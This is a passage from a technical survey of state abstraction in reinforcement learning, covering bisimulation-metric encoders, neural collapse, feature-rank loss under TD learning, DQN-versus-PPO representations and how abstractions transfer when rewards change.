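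$$|r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_s - r_t)^2\bigr] - \mathrm{Var}(r_s) - \mathrm{Var}(r_t)}$$

In the example, this gives √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0, as it should.

### Testing the metric loss by itself

Most of the early experiments measured how much reward an agent earned, which is only indirect evidence about its encoder. An agent with DBC might do well because of the metric loss, the transition model, the value estimates or some detail of the network. Luo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these factors in 370 task configurations based on the DeepMind Control Suite.

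They compared five metric methods: DBC; DBC with bounded vectors; MICo; RAP; and SimSR, which follows MICo's recursion but measures the angle between vectors and uses a learned transition model. The two baselines were SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which has a metric loss. SAC's encoder learns only from the agent's own objectives, while DeepMDP adds a reward-prediction loss and a self-prediction loss:

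$$J_{\mathrm{RP}} = \bigl(\hat r(\phi(x),a) - r\bigr)^2, \qquad J_{\mathrm{ZP}} = -\log \hat P\bigl(\bar\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\bigr)$$

Here x is the observation and x′ is the next one. The two losses correspond to the two conditions of bisimulation, that merged states have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each merged class. DeepMDP aims to learn the same abstraction as the metric methods, but through prediction instead of matching distances.

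In 230 of the configurations, the agent received the robot's state as a list of numbers, with random noise added as extra entries. In 30 of these, a random matrix also mixed the state and noise, so every entry contained some of both. The other 140 configurations used images with backgrounds such as photographs, videos or random pixels. In 56 of them, the final test used different backgrounds from those in training.

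To measure what the encoder discards, Luo and colleagues introduced the denoising factor. For each observation, they generate others with the same task-relevant state but different noise, and take the average distance between the encoded vectors, Pos. They also take the average distance to observations drawn at random, Neg. The denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

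If changing the noise moves the vector by 0.2 on average and random observations are 0.8 apart, the factor is (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. It is 1 if the noise has no effect on the vector, and 0 if changing only the noise moves the vector as far as switching to a random observation. An encoder that kept only one relevant fact, such as whether the robot was upright, would also score 1, so a high factor does not show that the encoder has kept everything it should. The measure therefore can't distinguish a bisimulation from a coarser abstraction such as Q*-irrelevance.

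SimSR earned the most reward and had the highest denoising factor on most of the tasks with numerical states, and RAP did best on most of the tasks with images. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier comparisons had often left out, were strong baselines. For these two, the greyscale videos used in earlier work were barely harder than a plain background, so success on those videos is weak evidence that a metric loss helps. Random pixels were the hardest background, though they look much less like a real distraction than the videos do.

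Much of the difference between the methods came from layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each vector to a standard mean and spread. In most of the methods, the encoder for images already included it but the one for numerical states did not. Luo and colleagues added it to the latter and compared scores on six tasks, where the maximum is 1,000. Averaged over the six, the scores were:

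| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with bounded vectors | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

SimSR gained nothing from layer normalisation, perhaps because it already scaled its vectors to a fixed length. With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without any metric loss. SimSR also depends on its self-prediction loss, and its performance fell sharply when Luo and colleagues removed it.

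In their most direct test, SAC trained one encoder and used it to act, while a second encoder learned from the same data through the metric loss alone. The second encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only by self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not further improve the denoising factor, and adding reward prediction improved it little.

These results are evidence against training an encoder to match distances. They don't count against bisimulation as a description of what the encoder should discard, because self-prediction corresponds to half of the definition of bisimulation. The two-encoder test may favour self-prediction, because it used the six tasks with numerical states, where the noise is drawn afresh at every step and so can't be predicted. A video is partly predictable from its previous frames, so an encoder trained only to predict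 its own next vector is less likely to discard it. All the experiments used SAC on simulated robots, mostly in locomotion.

### Changing the distance or dropping it

One possible reason for the weak results is the way these methods measure the distance between vectors. DBC weights every entry equally, everywhere. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, let the weights depend on the pair:

$$d(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^{\top}\, G(z,z')\,(z-z')}$$

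A small network outputs the matrix G, whose form guarantees that the distance is positive for different vectors. They also scale its diagonal entries to add up to 1, since the network could otherwise fit the targets just by making all the weights larger or smaller. In a version of DBC with a deterministic transition model, replacing the fixed distance with this one raised the average return on all four tasks they tried, over five runs each:

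| Task | Fixed distance | PAMD |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 710 | 818 |
| Running (cheetah) | 350 | 524 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 630 | 860 |
| Hopping | 33 | 181 |

PAMD also stayed well ahead on the running task when they put natural videos in the background.

Roh and colleagues also show that a falling metric loss is weak evidence that the encoder has improved. They froze an encoder and trained only the distance. When the distance was an unrestricted network that took both vectors and output a number, the loss soon fell to a low level. With PAMD, the loss levelled off well above zero, and it reached a comparably low level only when the encoder could change too. In a full agent, the unrestricted distance led to much lower returns than SimSR's usual one.

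PAMD reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a vector's first entry encodes the robot's position and its second the background, and G gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Two vectors that differ by 1 in the background are then only 0.1 apart, but the second part of the network receives the vectors themselves and can still recover the background from them. Roh and colleagues measured returns, not the denoising factor, so their results don't show how much of the background the encoder discards. They also describe their comparison with other recent methods as uncontrolled, so it remains unclear whether PAMD adds anything to self-prediction with layer normalisation.

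Other recent work drops the metric loss. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split each encoded image into two vectors. They train one to stay the same when the image's appearance changes and to predict its own next value, and they give the policy only that vector. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, aim for bisimulation itself. Their model-based agent, VIBES, learns vectors that predict the reward and the next vector. A second network, the adversary, predicts the next vector from the whole history of observations and actions. If it predicts better than the agent's own model, the current vector must have lost useful information, and training corrects this.

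On six robot tasks with unfamiliar videos, changing colours and a moving camera, VIBES had an average return of 701. DBC had 68, the lowest of the eleven methods compared. Without the adversary, VIBES still had 606, slightly more than the best earlier method's 599. As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, predicting rewards and the next vector seems to account for most of the benefit.

On a task with two jointed links and a target, VIBES also placed observations close together if they differed only by a rotation of the arm and the target. Unlike the mirror images in the four-cell grid, these observations match under bisimulation without any relabelling of actions, because the same joint movements work at every angle.

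Freed and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the best solutions of their objective are bisimulations. But an encoder that keeps every detail also satisfies the definition of a bisimulation, so the proof does not explain why VIBES drops the background. Freed and colleagues attribute the loss of background to the limited information the vectors can carry, since they all have length 1 and the encoder adds a fixed amount of random noise to them.

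They also checked which images were encoded near each other on a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. With VIBES, 8 per cent of an image's five nearest neighbours from other episodes had the same scene, compared with 41 per cent for DreamerV3, an agent that learns to reconstruct its observations. The figure would be about 1 per cent for an encoder that ignored the background. Yet the two agents' returns did not differ significantly, at 562 for VIBES and 607 for DreamerV3, which had about three times as many parameters. A large enough network can evidently keep much irrelevant detail and still earn as much reward.

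## What ordinary model-free networks merge

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, plain SAC was a strong baseline even though none of its losses was designed to filter noise. Like SAC, most model-free agents have no training objective that specifies which observations to treat alike. Training changes their encoders only to reduce errors in the values or the policy. Whether this alone makes an encoder merge states depends on what the losses penalise.

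### Sufficiency and minimality

An encoder is sufficient if the rest of the network can compute the right outputs from its vectors. A sufficient encoder is minimal if it keeps only the information needed for those outputs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) requires an optimal representation to be both. The network must still be able to reach the lowest possible loss, and no other encoder that allows this may use fewer distinct vectors.

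If the outputs are optimal action values, a sufficient encoder gives different vectors to any two states with different rows in the Q* table. Grouping states by their vectors therefore gives a Q*-irrelevant partition, and a minimal encoder gives the coarsest such partition. In the eight-state example, an encoder that gives each state its own vector is sufficient, but a minimal encoder uses only five vectors.

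A network that computes Q* correctly must have a sufficient encoder. The claim that it has discarded everything irrelevant to the reward is much stronger, because it requires the encoder to be minimal as well. Echchahed and Castro note that keeping too little information rules out the optimal policy, while keeping too much can slow learning.

### Differences that the output ignores

Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 features and the agent has four actions. The network multiplies the feature vector h(s) by a matrix W with four rows and 512 columns, and adds a constant for each action. Two states s and t get the same four values exactly when

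$$W\,\bigl(h(s) - h(t)\bigr) = 0$$

This is four equations in 512 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 508 dimensions. The two vectors can differ by any amount in any of these directions without changing the output.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's network has three features. The first is the value of driving, the second is the value of unloading, and the third is 10 if the walls are red and 0 if they are grey. W gives zero weight to the third. The red depot is then (2, 1, 10), the grey depot (2, 1, 0) and the red door (1, 4, 10). Every action value is correct, but the two depots are 10 apart even though they have the same action values, while the red depot and the red door, which have different values, are only about 3.2 apart.

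Training on the value loss does not directly correct this. If the network's estimate for action a is too high by e, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to the features is e times row a of W, which has no component in the ignored directions. The features may still drift in those directions, because all states share the encoder's weights and W changes during training, but removing a difference there does not lower the loss. If ordinary networks do merge states, something besides the value loss must contribute.

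### Weight decay and other regularisation

One candidate is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, study its effect in a simplified model that treats the last layer's features as free variables and penalises their size directly. Without a penalty, the features that fit the targets y(s) exactly have the form

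$$h(s) = W^{+} y(s) + (I - W^{+}W)\, z(s)$$

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and z(s) is arbitrary. The first term produces the output, and the second lies entirely in the directions that W ignores. With a penalty, the second term costs something and gains nothing. The red depot's vector has a squared length of 105, which falls to 5 if the third entry becomes 0. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues prove that the second term disappears in the limit even as the penalties shrink towards zero.

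This leaves h(s) = W⁺y(s), so states with equal targets get identical vectors. If the targets were the optimal action values, the network would merge exactly the states that Q*-irrelevance allows to be merged.

Trained networks come close to this under some conditions. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, first reported that the last layer's features can shrink to as many dimensions as there are targets, but not without regularisation. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same shrinkage in several layers before the output. One of their networks predicted a car's speed and steering angle from images. It collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005. With 0.0005 or less it did not collapse, but it still reached a low error on both training and test data, so good predictions are not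 evidence of minimality. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or a deeper network can also cause collapse.

Regularisation that is too strong can also remove information that the outputs need. In the simplified model, this starts when the product of the two penalty strengths reaches the smallest variance of the targets in any direction. If an agent's four action values mostly rise and fall together, the targets vary least in the differences between actions, which the agent needs in order to choose one. On five robot-control tasks, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues found higher test errors in collapsed networks than in the others.

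All these networks learned from fixed targets. A value network's targets change as it learns, because they include its own estimates of later values.

### What temporal-difference learning adds

Q-learning is one form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which an agent's targets include its own estimates for the next state. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, show that TD learning leaves traces of the transitions in the values even if there is no reward at all. For a fixed policy with transition matrix P, and in continuous time, the values follow

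$$V_t = V^{\pi} + e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^{\pi})$$

so the part of the error along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. Errors that vary little between a state and its likely successors have a λ near 1 and last longest.

In an environment with two states and no rewards, the agent stays put with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the initial estimates are 3 and 1. The average of the two estimates shrinks at the rate 0.1, and the difference between them at the rate 0.28. By time 10 the estimates are about 0.80 and 0.67, so they become nearly equal long before they reach their true value of 0. Monte Carlo learning, which moves each estimate towards the return the agent received, would shrink both at the same rate, so their ratio would stay at 3 to 1.

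TD learning can therefore make the values of states similar because of the transitions rather than the reward. The result is less clear for the features. If rewards are sparse, the network can predict values near zero by shrinking its output weights, and the features then almost stop changing. When Lyle and Rowland add a very large number of extra value predictions with fixed random output weights, and there is no reward, the features align with the slowest-changing eigenvectors of P. When they also let the output weights change, the features behave differently.

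In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse two-layer networks that learn both layers at once, in a constructed family of environments where the targets depend on unknown quadratic functions of the observation. They prove that the first informative TD update aligns the hidden features more closely with the part of the target that depends on these functions. An earlier stage with no reward of its own can learn useful features from a later stage's estimate even while that estimate is inaccurate. The theorem concerns what the features gain and does not rule out their keeping everything else they encoded at the start.

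### Loss of feature rank

TD learning can also reduce the number of directions that the features use. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by collecting the feature vectors for a sample of states and actions in a matrix Φ. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how far the vectors extend in each direction. The effective rank is the number of directions that account for 99 per cent of their sum:

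$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi) = \min\Bigl\{k : \frac{\sum_{i \le k}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} \ge 0.99\Bigr\}$$

They trained deep Q-networks (DQN), which apply Q-learning to a neural network, on fixed recordings of Atari games. Only 20 to 100 of the 512 directions remained active. The rank did not collapse when they trained a network directly on Q* in a small grid world, or on Monte Carlo returns. It did collapse when they restarted the network from scratch before each round of fitting. They therefore attributed the loss to bootstrapping, in which a network's targets come from its own earlier estimates. In the grid world, the features also became worse at fitting Q*, so the network was losing distinctions it needed. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) described a related problem, in which networks lose the ability to fit new targets during training.

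Later work makes the loss look less general. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), plain DQN on a simplified Breakout started at about 107 of 128 directions and rose to about 119. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports that rank rises when an agent gathers experience from more copies of the environment at once. But in *R2R2* (2026), the rank of a baseline agent on a humanoid running task still collapsed with 20 updates per environment step.

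Low rank does not always hurt performance either. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SAC with very wide value networks and 16 updates per step. On a running task, the rank fell and more than three quarters of the units became dormant, but the agent's return was still rising after 60,000 steps. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) also found agents that learned well with low effective rank, although sharp drops in rank tended to accompany failures.

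None of these measurements is a count of merged states. An encoder that placed a hundred corridor squares at 1, 2, 3 and so on along a single line would have an effective rank of 1 but merge none of them. Another encoder could merge states that differ only in wall colour and still have a high effective rank, if it spread the remaining differences over hundreds of directions.

For the same reason, a narrow layer does not have to merge any states, because one real number can distinguish any number of them if the rest of the network can decode it precisely enough. An encoder with limited capacity may still be unable to compute every other detail in addition to those it needs. But larger networks do not always compress less. In the supervised image classifiers of *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), effective rank fell during training, faster and further in larger networks.

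### Separate encoders for values and actions

What an encoder keeps also depends on its outputs. Many agents, like SAC, have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an inspector who accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only two abstract states, one for good parts and one for defective ones. The critic needs the number of parts left, because more parts mean more reward to come, but this number doesn't help to choose an action.

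They tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO adjusts the policy directly and uses value estimates to make the adjustments less noisy. Usually the actor and critic share an encoder. Garcin and colleagues gave each its own and estimated how much information its vectors contained about several quantities, compared with the shared encoder:

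| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic retained more information about which level the agent was in, which partly determines how much reward remains. The rise in the actor's information about value is surprising because its encoder was not trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues attribute the rise to the critic's influence on the policy, which led the agent to observations with more information about value. The fraction of the available information that the actor's encoder extracted did not change significantly.

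### DQN and PPO in the same maze

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) looked more directly at which states a network represents as similar. They used a maze from an experiment with mice, where reaching the goal requires six left-or-right decisions. The agent receives a top-down view of the maze, can move in four directions, and gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

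They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO. Both had the same encoder, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. The DQN network output four action values, and the PPO network output a policy and a value estimate. Both agents learned to solve the maze.

Halvagal and colleagues then recorded the hidden vectors for every state and subtracted their mean. For each pair of states they calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. They averaged the similarity separately over pairs that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, which may relabel actions, and over pairs with the same optimal action. With DQN, similarity was high for the homomorphic pairs and low for the pairs that shared an optimal action. With PPO, the pattern was reversed.

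The two kinds of pair overlap too little to explain the result. Homomorphic pairs make up 2.4 per cent of all pairs, and pairs that share an optimal action make up 30 per cent. Of the homomorphic pairs, 62 per cent also share an optimal action, but only 5 per cent of the pairs that share an optimal action are homomorphic. PPO's high similarity for same-action pairs therefore can't come from the few that are also homomorphic. These figures also suggest that PPO's encoder keeps more than the best action. Homomorphic pairs share an optimal action twice as often as other pairs do, so they should have been more similar than average if the encoder grouped states purely by action, but their similarity stayed near the average.

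However, a network can give two states very similar vectors without merging them. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they can be distinguished by the sign of the second entry. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it is 1 for (1, 1) and (5, 5), even though an output layer could compute very different values from them. In this maze, DQN cannot have merged all the homomorphic pairs. In 38 per cent of them, the two states have different optimal actions, and a network that gave both states the same vector would choose the same action in both.

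It is also unclear from the maze why DQN treats these states as similar. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the symmetry induced by the value function coincides with the homomorphism here. DQN may simply place states with similar values close together. Testing which explanation is right would require states like p and r in the eight-state example, which have the same action values but lead to different rewards at different times.

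The experiment also did not show that any detail was unrecoverable. One could look for a detail with a probe, a small model trained to read a given fact from hidden vectors. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for an agent's planned moves in a box-pushing game. The analysis assumes that each state has one observation, so it does not test whether the encoder ignores details such as wall colour.

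### Other algorithms and environments

DQN and PPO differ in the experience they learn from as well as in their outputs. DQN learns from stored experience, including that of earlier policies, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns action values, as DQN does, but from current experience, as PPO does. They trained it, and retrained DQN and PPO, on a smaller maze with four decisions, random starting positions and extra rewards for approaching the goal. SARSA's vectors were similar for homomorphic pairs, as DQN's were, and only weakly similar for pairs that shared an action. This is good evidence that the difference between DQN's and PPO's vectors comes from whether the agent learns values or a policy, not from how it collects its data.

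The contrast was weaker in Cartpole and Pong. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Only DQN gave mirrored pairs more similar vectors than random pairs. But both networks gave high similarity to states that shared an action and negative similarity to states that did not, so DQN grouped states by action here too. In Pong, DQN's similarity for mirrored states was only slightly above the baseline, and PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers. Neither game has a known exact reduction, so the researchers used mirror images in place of the full set of equivalent states.

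Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's grouping to help an agent moving to another game with a similar symmetry. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and continued training on a second game for up to 20 million steps. The table gives average scores at the end of training over three random seeds, first for agents trained from scratch and then for the pretrained agents.

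| Second game | First game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

Training on another game first raised DQN's score in five of the six cases and PPO's in one. Only one of DQN's gains, on Breakout after Space Invaders, was larger than the standard deviation of the scores from scratch. Halvagal and colleagues connect DQN's large drop on Pong after Space Invaders to a change of symmetry, since Space Invaders is symmetric from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. But Breakout is also symmetric from left to right, and DQN's score on Pong rose slightly after training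 on Breakout. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between grouping and transfer as a correlation. A causal test would be to train PPO with an extra loss that gives symmetric states similar representations and see whether it transfers better.

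## What happens to merged states when the reward changes or there are many goals

When Halvagal and colleagues moved agents from one Atari game to another, the images, transitions and reward all changed at once. Changing the reward in the eight-state example while keeping the states, transitions and discount factor of 0.5 fixed shows the effect of the reward alone.

### The same eight states under other rewards

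If every reward is zero, all eight states fit in one class under every grade, even bisimulation, because the rewards match and every action leads back into the class with probability 1. Going right still leads from r to w and from q to u, but no reward depends on which of those states is reached.

At the other extreme, every state has its own reward for each action, unrelated to all the others. Then no two states are bisimilar, not even p and p′, so the wall colour becomes relevant. No two states have the same action values either, because going left leads to T from every state, and the values of going left therefore differ by exactly as much as the rewards for it. Only π*-irrelevance can still merge most of the states, since with two actions it never needs more than two groups.

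Less drastic changes affect the grades differently:

| Reward function | Coarsest bisimulation | Coarsest Q*-irrelevant partition |
|---|---|---|
| original | {p, p′} {r} {q} {w} {u} {v} {T} | {p, p′, r, q} {w} {u} {v} {T} |
| zero everywhere | one class | one class |
| unrelated rewards | eight classes | eight classes |
| going right from u pays 3 instead of 2 | same as the original | {p, p′, r} {q} {w} {u} {v} {T} |
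| every sign reversed | same as the original | {p, p′, r} {q, T} {w} {u} {v} |

If going right from u earns a reward of 3, going right from q is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so q no longer matches p. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the rewards at w and u into penalties. The agent can avoid the penalty at u by going left, so both actions in q are now worth 0, as they are in T. It can't avoid the penalty at w, so going right from r is worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, the same as going right from p.

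Multiplying every reward by a positive number α and adding a constant β preserves Q*-irrelevance. Each optimal action value becomes αQ* + β/(1 − γ), so equal values stay equal. This guarantee does not hold for a negative α, because the best action in a state may become the worst.

An agent that kept its old Q*-classes could still act optimally in both of the last two cases, by always going right if u gives a reward of 3 and always going left if the signs are reversed. But suppose u gives a reward of 3 and going left from p, p′, r or q gives 1.2. Going right is worth 1 in p, p′ and r but 1.5 in q, so the best action is left in the first three states and right in q. The old abstraction puts all four states in one class, so the agent must lose reward in at least one of them.

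### Which reward changes preserve a bisimulation

Reversing the signs is one example of a one-to-one relabelling, which replaces each reward by another number and never gives two different rewards the same new number. Any such relabelling preserves bisimulation if rewards are deterministic. Let f be the relabelling and let the new reward be r′(s,a) = f(r(s,a)). Because f is one-to-one,

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r'(s,a) = r'(t,a)$$

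Two states therefore meet the reward condition after the relabelling exactly when they met it before. The transition condition does not depend on reward, so the same partitions are bisimulations before and after, and the coarsest one is unchanged.

Random rewards can break this, because the definition compares only expected rewards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability in one state and always gives 1 in another. Both expected rewards are 1. If we relabel 2 as 10 and leave 0 and 1 alone, the expected rewards become 5 and 1. The result holds again if the definition compares full reward distributions.

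Raising the pay at u is not a relabelling of this kind, because w also paid 2 and still does. It preserves the bisimulation for a more general reason. If φ is a bisimulation, it remains one under every new reward that depends only on the class and the action:

$$r'(s,a) = g(\phi(s), a)$$

The coarsest bisimulation may become coarser, as it does when every reward is zero, but the old classes are still safe to use. In the eight-state example, the new reward has to satisfy only two equations: going left must give the same reward in p and p′, and so must going right. {p, p′, r, q} remains a Q*-irrelevant class only if six equations hold, two of which involve the discount factor and the optimal values of later states. Zhang and colleagues reused a walking robot's encoder for standing and running, relying on the new rewards to depend only on details that the walking reward had made relevant.

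### Reward-predictive abstractions

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare two kinds of abstraction that an agent might carry over to a new task. A value-predictive abstraction keeps what the agent needs to predict values under a particular policy. If the policy is optimal and the abstraction merges states exactly when their action values agree, it is the coarsest Q*-irrelevant one. A reward-predictive abstraction keeps enough to predict the expected reward at every step of any sequence of actions:

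$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_t] = g_t(\phi(s), a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

If transitions are deterministic, the coarsest abstraction with this property is the coarsest bisimulation. This is because when two states yield the same rewards for every sequence of actions, taking the same action in both leads to two states that also yield the same rewards for every sequence of actions.

With random transitions, a reward-predictive abstraction can be coarser than bisimulation. In one state described earlier, going right leads with equal probability to a later reward of 4 or to no reward. The expected reward is 2, the same as after going right from r, so a reward-predictive abstraction may merge that state with r, though bisimulation does not.

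Matching expected rewards can even merge states with different optimal values. Suppose one state leads to a room where actions L and R both give a reward of 0.5. Another state leads at random to one of two rooms, one where only L gives a reward of 1 and one where only R does. Any fixed sequence of actions gets 0.5 on average from either state, but an agent that first checks which room it is in gets 1 from the second state. Vereecken and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the tasks. They merge states by predictions of "outcomes", which are compact observations that bear on reward and mean the same in every task. They prove that policies transfer optimally between tasks in which reacting to events gives no advantage over a fixed plan.

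Lehnert and Littman learn reward-predictive abstractions using successor features, which are discounted counts of future events. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier depot-and-door example unloads at the door and then follows its best plan. It makes deliveries at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted count of 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3, and drives at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a discounted count of 2/3. With a reward of 3 per delivery, unloading is worth 3 × 4/3 = 4, as before. If each drive now has a reward of −0.6, the robot can calculate the new value of the same behaviour without further experience, as 4 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 3.6.

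The counts are correct only for the policy that produced them. If the penalty for driving became so large that the robot should stay put, the old counts would not reflect this. Lehnert and Littman prove that learning successor features by temporal-difference updates on a linear network gives the same sequence of value estimates as learning the values directly. They therefore also require the encoder's vector for the current state to predict, through a linear map for each action, both the next reward and the discounted sum of future vectors. If each abstract state has its own entry in the vector, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, an encoder that makes both predictions exactly is a bisimulation.

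In one experiment, encoders were trained on a 100-cell grid with barriers, then used unchanged on a grid with different barriers and goals. Each encoder had only 50 dimensions, so it had to give some cells similar vectors. The reward-predictive encoder grouped neighbouring cells, while the value-predictive encoder grouped cells whose values in the first task were similar, including two different corners. With the value-predictive encoder, the agent almost never found a good policy in the second task and was still wandering when the trial ended after 5,000 steps. With the reward-predictive encoder, the agent often found a near-optimal route of at most 22 steps, and it needed less data than an agent that estimated a full model of the second grid from scratch.

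### What carries over from one combination lock to another

Lehnert and Littman test the limits of this more precisely with combination locks. Each lock has three dials with the digits 0 to 4, so it has 125 states. Each of three actions turns one dial by one digit. On the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random after every step, and the agent earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show 4. Ignoring the right dial reduces the 125 states to 25 without losing anything that affects the reward.

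They calculated a reward-predictive abstraction and a Q*-irrelevant one for this lock, then ran Q-learning with each on two other locks. For comparison, they also ran Q-learning on all 125 states and with a hand-coded abstraction that ignored whichever dial was broken. Both test locks had a new combination, and the left dial turned in the opposite direction.

| | Broken dial | Reward-predictive abstraction | Q*-irrelevant abstraction |
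|---|---|---|---|
| first test lock | right, as in training | nearly as fast as the hand-coded one | slower than no abstraction |
| second test lock | middle | slower than no abstraction | slower than no abstraction |

The Q*-irrelevant abstraction fails even when the right dial is still the broken one, because it merges settings that require different actions on a test lock. On the training lock, the settings (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) of the left and middle dials are all four turns from the combination. Turning either dial from any of these settings brings the agent one step closer, so their action values are identical and Q*-irrelevance merges them. The combination of the first test lock is (2, 3), so the agent should turn the middle dial at (2, 2) and the left dial at (1, 3). No single action is best in both, so an agent that can't tell them apart can't follow an optimal policy.

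The reward-predictive abstraction keeps these settings separate because different sequences of turns lead from them to the reward. It speeds up learning on the first test lock because the right dial is still irrelevant, even though both the reward and the transitions have changed. On the second test lock, the right dial is part of the combination, but the transferred abstraction hides it, so the agent does worse than one with no abstraction.

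### One abstraction for several goals

If an agent knows in advance that it will have several goals, it can combine their abstractions. The common refinement of φ₁ and φ₂ labels each state s with the pair (φ₁(s), φ₂(s)), so it merges two states only if both φ₁ and φ₂ merge them. If φ₁ is Q*-irrelevant for the first goal and φ₂ for the second, their common refinement is Q*-irrelevant for both, because splitting a class of states with equal Q*-values leaves smaller classes whose states still have equal Q*-values. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the coarsest such abstractions, no coarser abstraction than their common refinement is Q*-irrelevant for both goals.

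In the eight-state example, the common refinement of the Q*-classes for the original rewards and those for the rewards with reversed signs consists of {p, p′, r} and five single states. Suppose a third goal has the original rewards, except that w gives a reward of 3 instead of 2. Going right from r is then worth 1.5, which separates r from p. The common refinement for these three goals equals the bisimulation partition. A fourth goal that rewarded the agent for standing by a red wall would also split p from p′, and an agent that had to be ready for every possible reward function could not merge any states.

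Walsh and colleagues' algorithm for transferring abstractions applies this principle to tasks whose states consist of several variables. It solves each task in a sample of source tasks and builds an abstraction for each at a chosen grade. A variable is irrelevant to a source task if ignoring it merges only states that the task's abstraction already merges. The algorithm then keeps every variable that is relevant to at least one source task and ignores the rest in new tasks. The result may be finer than the common refinement, because the algorithm keeps or drops entire variables.

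The saving comes from solving small tasks and reusing the result on large ones. In Walsh and colleagues' grid world, the variables found at the a* grade leave one state per location, however many colours and counter values a new task has. They prove that, with a large enough sample of source tasks, their earlier guarantees for each grade carry over to the reduced task. With a small sample the guarantee can fail. If only one task in a thousand rewards the agent for the counter, the sample will probably miss that task, and the agent will be unable to see the counter when it comes up. They also note that keeping every variable that was ever relevant can be overcautious, and suggest that a less careful combination might lose a little reward but merge far more states.

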